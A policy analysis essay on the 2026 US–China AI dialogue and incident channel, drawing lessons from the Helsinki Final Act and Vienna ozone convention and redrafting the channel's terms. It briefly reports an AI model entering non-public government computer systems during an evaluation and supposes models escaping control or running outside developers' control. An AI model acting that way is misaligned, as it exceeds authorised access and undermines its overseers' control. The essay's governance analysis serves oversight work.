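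In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI at trade talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. At those talks, the American side, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

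### One agreement in two vocabularies

The US and Chinese governments published separate accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed to in September. The White House published its account as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese account appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both accounts' sentences on AI together.

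| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
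| Alerts | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it, but the Chinese text still uses the Chinese term for "artificial intelligence" throughout. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human. If American officials use "super intelligence" for all AI, as Trump wants, the two texts cover the same systems. If they later adopt the researchers' meaning, they could argue that an accident with a less capable model falls outside the agreement.

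The word "incident" is a bigger problem because, as Stan notes, the White House did not define it. The verbs are also weak in both languages. A duty to "exchange views" is easy to fulfil, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development. The text contains no path to a binding rule, so by Floridi's indicators its best feature is the date for a second meeting.

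China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, later said the leaders had also agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). That goes beyond the sentences on AI in either text.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said the next meeting between Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), a week later the governments still had not announced a separate date for the round of talks due that month.

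The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether their officials held a separate round of talks. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither a separate round nor the incident channel. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that the technology always remains under human control.

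Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent was more specific the next day, in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. Later he said the two sides agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

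The broad promise would rule out ship defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles, which several navies already have. The narrow promise would allow those defences, and also drones that choose their own targets, as long as a person had ordered the operation. It would require little change from the United States, where a Pentagon directive revised in 2023 already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

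Xinhua's account of the meeting between Trump and Xi contains no military pledge. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later, neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

### An alert channel without a threshold

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people have compared the September channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The June 1963 hotline agreement between Washington and Moscow specified the telegraph equipment, the cable route, and each government's duty to deliver messages promptly to its leader. But public statements about the AI channel do not specify who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

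A recent accident illustrates the second question. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. An American official could reasonably think the accident did not concern China, while a Chinese official could reasonably want to know that an American model had entered a foreign government's computers without anyone intending it.

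Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If a Chinese model escaped its developers' control and started probing American power stations, Beijing could send a warning. American officials would still have to decide whether to believe it, and they have no agreed procedure for asking for proof.

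A telephone link between the American and Chinese militaries does not guarantee that they will talk. They already had one in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. In September the two sides promised to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication as soon as possible, which might help.

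Silence on the channel could also be misleading. If nobody has defined an incident, a year without reports might mean that nothing went wrong, that officials thought the accidents too small to report, or that they hid them. As with the ban on biological weapons, a government that kept quiet would run little risk of being caught. An official who took the silence as good news would be falsely assured by the channel itself rather than by the publicity around it.

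### The people who value a habit of talking

Supporters of the agreement mostly see it as a start. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), specialists at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, make this argument most directly in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. They want the two governments to be used to speaking before an emergency arises. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on the subject. Xiao thinks practical cooperation can exist alongside competition.

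In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, another Beijing think tank, sees the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder them.

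However, the two countries had already begun a habit of talking in Geneva, and one change of US president ended it. The new dialogue also owes much to the leaders' rapport. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump meant this as reassurance, but a crisis system should also work under other leaders.

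### The critics

*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) describes Xi's September visit as "marked more by pomp than substance". The more serious hawkish complaint predates the 2026 texts. In April 2024, a month before the Geneva talks, Matt Pottinger and Mike Gallagher argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Biden's policy of managing competition with China valued process over results and bred complacency. Pottinger had been a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Gallagher had chaired the House committee on competition with China. Like the Committee on the Present Danger in the 1970s, they worried about a whole policy of easing tension rather than the terms of one agreement.

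A hawk could make a narrower case against the AI dialogue. China might use it to seek better access to American chips and models, or to learn about weaknesses in American systems from alerts while keeping its own accidents secret. Brookings lists China's access to American models and the dialogue's relationship to chip controls among the issues the governments still have to address. If American officials relaxed those controls to keep the talks going, critics could point to a concrete loss.

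Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, worried that a weak text would lead to a strong one, whereas critics of symbolic agreements usually complain that it will not. After the September summit he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

### Whether anything stronger was available

Stronger proposals existed in September 2026. Some people in the American technology industry were calling for slower development, and that week members of Congress proposed sweeping restrictions, including a ban on superintelligence. But Trump and Xi had both rejected the calls to slow down, according to *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026).

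Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen he again said he would not allow strong regulation, but he did not claim that the dialogue had made it unnecessary. His position, much the same as the one the United States took towards the AI summits, suggests that the United States would not have agreed to a bilateral treaty. A modest incident channel is very unlikely to have displaced a binding rule that one of the two presidents opposed.

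The talks with China could still become a substitute for domestic regulation later. If Congress came close to passing a strict AI law, opponents might argue that the country should wait for the talks. That argument would be unusually persuasive because many Americans fear that domestic rules would let China overtake the United States. The talks could also help the law's supporters by giving them some evidence that China takes the risks seriously. Which side benefits probably depends on what the talks produce.

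### Chips, models and weapons

Competition over AI has continued through all of these agreements. On 2 December 2024, sixteen days after the Lima meeting, the Biden administration imposed new controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and China responded by banning exports of several minerals to the United States. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres.

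This timing counts against the hawks' fear that talks would soften American policy. The administration tightened controls just when it had most reason to avoid annoying Xi. It had loosened them in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, but that was five months before the two leaders agreed to hold AI talks. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them as they tried to develop their own.

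Neither government has promised to limit its models. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. He also said that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition". He was trying to show that competition would not undermine the pledge, but this also means that the pledge does not restrain competition.

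Military AI is harder to assess because much of the work is secret. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. In September 2025 China paraded uncrewed combat aircraft and large uncrewed submarines through Beijing. Both countries could keep building such weapons under the narrow version of the Shenzhen pledge. If the pledge did stop them from giving AI command of major operations, they might put more effort into automating smaller ones, a form of displacement. There is no evidence yet that either has changed its plans.

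### What the agreements cost and whom they reassured

None of these texts needed the Senate's consent, so no president had to back new weapons to win votes, as Carter and Obama did. The texts mostly took up time and attention. An hour-long meeting in Shenzhen covered AI along with tariffs, farm exports and Iran, and Bessent handles both trade and AI. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed there, thought the two governments might start with farm trade because it was easier than AI or chips and could show results sooner. If so, farm trade was more likely to draw attention away from AI than the reverse.

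The agreements do not seem to have made officials less worried. Alarm over Mythos helped to produce the talks. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, but he did so before the September agreement, so it cannot have caused his confidence. Xi was still calling for human control of AI two months after the agreement.

There is less evidence about the public. In the Pew surveys, American concern about AI stayed almost level through the period that included the Geneva and Lima meetings, but many respondents had probably never heard of either. A general poll would not show much about the effect of the 2026 agreements, because they are too recent and came amid too much other news about AI.

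The Shenzhen pledge is the most likely of these texts to give false assurance. A headline such as "Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI" fits the broad version of what Bessent said, and a reader who saw only that could easily believe that the two countries had given up weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

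## How to write a declaration that does not become a substitute

The US–China incident channel is a weak agreement, but some weak agreements have led to stronger ones. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act and the 1985 Vienna Convention on ozone did not require anyone to give up a weapon or a chemical, yet binding treaties followed both.

### Helsinki: a date and a published text

On 1 August 1975 the United States, Canada and almost every country in Europe signed the Helsinki Final Act. They specified in the text that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty. Soviet leaders had wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, and they got a promise to respect them. Western governments got passages on human rights, family visits and the work of journalists. The 35 signatories also agreed to give 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops.

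Many people called this a sell-out. The exiled Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn said it betrayed Eastern Europe, and Ronald Reagan said all Americans should be against it. They thought Moscow had gained something real in return for promises it would ignore.

Moscow did ignore many of them, but the text made this hard to do quietly. The signatories had declared all its principles equally important, so Soviet diplomats could not dismiss the one on human rights without weakening the one on borders. Each government had also promised to publish the document, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full. It mentioned the individual's right to "know and act upon" his rights, which gave dissidents an official phrase to cite. It also set a date in June 1977 for officials to start preparing a review meeting in Belgrade.

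In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded a group in Moscow to collect evidence of violations of the Helsinki Final Act and send it to the signatories. Similar groups formed in other Soviet republics, and Czechoslovak dissidents launched Charter 77 the following January. The US Congress set up its own monitoring commission. At the Belgrade review meeting, the American delegate raised the cases of individual prisoners. The meeting produced almost nothing on human rights, but the governments agreed to meet again in Madrid in 1980.

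The Madrid meeting led to a conference in Stockholm, where in 1986 the governments lowered the threshold for announcing manoeuvres to 13,000 troops and accepted inspections that the host could not refuse. In 1990 NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a binding treaty, negotiated within the Helsinki framework, that limited tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe.

The Soviet authorities punished the monitors for their part in this. Police arrested Orlov in February 1977, a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp, and the last members closed the Moscow group in 1982. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the accord's human rights norms helped to bring down communism. He may be right, but the Soviet Union accepted inspections only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and the Final Act did not bring him to power. Because of the Final Act, however,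 a conference was already in session when he wanted a deal.

### Vienna: a deadline before the discovery

In March 1985 about 20 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They promised to cooperate on research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures". The negotiators had also tried and failed to restrict chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that scientists suspected of destroying ozone. Each side had proposed a restriction that it already largely met. The United States and its allies wanted a ban on most CFC spray cans, which they had largely stopped using. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, which its factories were well below.

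The convention provided for later protocols, which could contain the actual limits. A separate resolution asked the UN Environment Programme to organise more talks and call a conference, if possible in 1987, to adopt a protocol on CFCs. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The convention took effect only a year later, so its legal duties cannot have produced the protocol. The resolution and the talks it started contributed more.

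Luck helped too. Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits. A lawsuit was also pressing the American government to restrict CFCs at home, which gave American companies a reason to want the same rules for their foreign competitors.

The Montreal Protocol at first required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It also required a scientific review at least every four years, starting in 1990. That year governments agreed to end production in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

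A framework text with regular meetings does not guarantee a strong treaty. People study Helsinki and Vienna because they worked. The 1992 climate convention also had a secretariat, regular meetings and a provision for protocols, and global emissions kept rising. Parties to the biological weapons ban have held review conferences since 1980, and the treaty still has no inspectors.

### Seven features and what they cost

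The evidence is strongest for setting a review date. The Belgrade meeting gave the Moscow Helsinki Group a deadline, and the 1987 target kept the ozone negotiators working before anyone knew about the ozone hole. Reviews can fail, as Belgrade mostly did, and they take up officials' time.

A declaration that sets out a path to a binding treaty seems to need a deadline for reaching it. The parties to the 1963 test ban said they sought an end to all tests, and the parties to the biological weapons ban promised to keep negotiating about chemical weapons. Neither treaty set a deadline for these goals, and the chemical treaty took 21 years. However, governments that oppose a binding treaty may refuse to sign a declaration with such a clause. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director who warned against drifting into global governance, would presumably object to it.

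With an expiry date, leaders cannot keep pointing to an old declaration without deciding whether it is still enough. The first SALT limits on offensive missiles ran for five years, which put pressure on both sides to negotiate a successor. They missed the deadline by 20 months but kept to the old limits in the meantime. New START expired without a successor. In the invented example used earlier, a declaration cuts a risk by 2 percentage points and a binding rule would cut it by 30. If an expiry date creates a 50 percent chance of losing the declaration, the expected loss is 1 point of risk reduction. To make up for that, the date must raise the chance of a binding rule by at least 1/30, or about 3.3 percentage points.

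Naming the offices responsible for carrying out a declaration matters because leaders lose interest and leave. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and follow through, leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". This fits the Geneva talks, which lapsed when the American administration changed. But the Helsinki process had no permanent secretariat for its first fifteen years, so an office is useful but not essential. An office also costs money, and agencies may fight over who runs it.

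Public reporting makes failure visible but does not by itself prevent it. Under the 2015 Paris climate agreement, governments had to submit new emissions plans by February 2025. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that only 57 of 194 had done so by September. Anyone could count the missing plans, just as campaigners could count the companies that broke the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. But officials who expect to see a report in the newspapers may leave out the embarrassing parts.

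Outside monitors can track compliance when governments are unwilling to. The Helsinki groups had no official role in the accord, but they could measure their governments' conduct against its wording. Monitors of AI would need some access to companies or their records, and governments will resist that where secrets are involved. Dictatorships may also imprison the monitors.

The last feature is a plain statement of what the accord does not cover. Before Helsinki, President Gerald Ford said that signing would not mean recognising the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states, but this did little to quiet his critics. Kennedy's disclaimers about the test ban did not prevent some euphoria, although a similar message worked in the carbon tax experiment. A disclaimer probably works best in the agreement's text, where later readers and reporters will find it. A president who needs 67 Senate votes may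 not want one there, because it makes the agreement harder to celebrate.

Most of these features slow negotiations and drive some governments away. If the aim is to avoid substitution, the experiments on corporate pledges suggest that losing signatories does less harm than leaving the features out.

### Recent proposals for AI agreements

Finke's paper is about when governments should relax a cap on the computing power that developers may use to train an AI model. Such a cap would be a much stronger agreement than any summit declaration. Finke looked at nine past agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the biological weapons ban, and found that none specified the conditions under which the parties could declare the job done and stop. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave.

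Finke compares possible conditions for lifting the restrictions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily governments could verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether they have worked before. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it is a poor indicator of whether AI has become safe. Companies could also spend the last year preparing to race ahead. Progress in safety research is a more accurate test but harder to verify. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence of safety, because accidents with restricted models may not predict what unrestricted ones would do, and someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause an accident on purpose.

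The recommended agreement borrows from the Vienna Convention on ozone, which put off restrictions until governments knew more. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that, so the restrictions would start immediately and a new organisation would spend five years working out the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI systems escaping control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre. The aim is to give the others time to react if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

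If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This is a weakness because a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests letting a subset of the parties decide, which would help only if that government accepted their decision.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further. The draft, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². By their estimate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end AI chips outside monitored facilities.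 A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement, and each country could do its own checking. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. According to Finke, the conditions for ending it include an established consensus that methods for controlling such systems work.

If nobody agrees, Finke's cap can lapse after five years, while Scher and colleagues' halt continues until governments meet its conditions. Expiry is useful for a weak declaration because governments can no longer use it as an excuse, but it also removes a binding limit. A drafter worried about substitution should therefore set an early expiry date for the declaration and be much more careful about ending the treaty.

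Other proposals are closer to the existing US–China channel. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body that would define incidents, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review events afterwards. They model it on the two countries' talks on accidents at sea, which they think lasted because the meetings were regular and the subject narrow, though China cancelled those talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes expert proposals for a hotline on autonomous AI, limits on AI in nuclear systems and human control of major cyberattacks.

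*Incident reporting*, a short policy proposal, is more specific about procedure. Governments would report incidents within 48 hours through existing secure contact points, and the notice would describe the model, the failure and its effects, and whether the developer had contained it. According to the proposal, reporting would probably be most feasible if it were voluntary, confidential and free of penalties.

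Both the computing caps and the incident schemes replace words such as "serious" with something an official could check, give the work to a standing body, and are designed for two governments that distrust each other. They differ most on openness, because an incident scheme that published every notice would probably receive very few.

### The incident channel, redrafted

The following text is an invented example of how the September 2026 channel might look with these features. The one-hour threshold for disruption and the 48-hour summary come from *Incident reporting*.

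1. **Trigger.** Each government will notify the other within six hours of learning that an AI system developed or run on its territory has, without its operator's authorisation, entered a computer system in another country, disrupted critical infrastructure for more than an hour, or kept running on computers its developer does not control. A written summary will follow within 48 hours.
2. **Contact office.** Notices will go to one named office in each capital. Staff able to assess a technical report will be on duty day and night and will acknowledge each notice within an hour.
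3. **Tests.** The offices will test the line every week and hold two exercises a year, one of them unannounced.
4. **Yearly report.** Each January the governments will publish the number of notices and tests, and how quickly each office answered. If they cannot agree on a joint report, each will publish its own.
5. **Expiry.** The arrangement will end on 31 December 2029 unless both governments renew it in writing. By June 2029 they will meet to decide whether to replace it with a binding duty to notify.
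6. **Limits.** This arrangement does not restrict the development, sale or military use of any AI system. It gives neither government a right to inspect the other's systems.

The trigger would have covered OpenAI's accident in Australia in June 2026, whether or not the model had reached patients' records. The words "without its operator's authorisation" exclude deliberate spying, which neither government would report anyway. A government could abuse this exception by calling an accident a deliberate operation, though few would want to take responsibility for an attack they had not ordered.

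The six-hour deadline starts when the government learns of the incident. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, so a deadline counted from the incident itself would often pass before any official knew. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that a threshold works only if it is clear who has which data at each stage. To make the channel fast, the United States would need a faster reporting rule for its own companies. The declaration would therefore give Congress a reason to pass a binding law, whereas critics fear it would become a substitute for one.

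Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to set up a pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. These are the usual model for the contact office, and they operate around the clock (Al-Sayed 2026, *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*). The existing US–China lines are much slower. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that the defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice for a call, and that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001.

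Tests would show earlier whether anyone was likely to answer the telephone, though no clause can guarantee that they will. Operators on the 1963 Washington–Moscow hotline tested it every hour. Legislators would learn from the yearly report if one office kept missing the unannounced exercises. The report would also make a year without notices easier to interpret, since readers would know that the line worked. They would still need verification, which this draft lacks, to know whether a government had hidden an accident.

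A new American president will take office in January 2029 and have eleven months before the expiry date to decide whether to keep the channel. The president could drop it only by letting it expire on that date, which everyone would know in advance.

Brookings has argued for a modest exchange of technical best practices, which the two sides would not negotiate like an arms control deal. That would be quicker, because the governments could easily spend a year arguing over the word "authorisation". They could avoid this by starting with the office and the tests, which need no definition of an incident, and adding the trigger later. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, according to AsiaOne, and could name two offices there without settling anything else.

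### Drafting and political will

The obvious objection is that governments sign weak texts because they want them weak. If they wanted a trigger and an expiry date, they would have included them, and if someone talked them into it, they could ignore both. At Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said he opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean.

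The objection is right about any given moment, but political will changes, sometimes quickly. According to Lawfare, before the 1963 hotline, Soviet diplomats in Washington sent messages home by telegraph runner. The Cuban missile crisis convinced both governments that this was too slow, and they signed the hotline agreement eight months later. Hatz describes research on the years after 1944, when the shock of the atomic bomb led governments to consider plans for international control that would normally have seemed naive. Those plans failed, so a shock does not guarantee an agreement. But such periods are short, and negotiators can use them better if they already have a working office and a scheduled meeting.

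Good drafting also makes a lack of will easier to see. A government may have many legitimate reasons to reject a computing cap, but it has fewer for refusing to name an office or test a telephone line. If it refuses even these steps, the public has less reason to feel reassured by the announcement.
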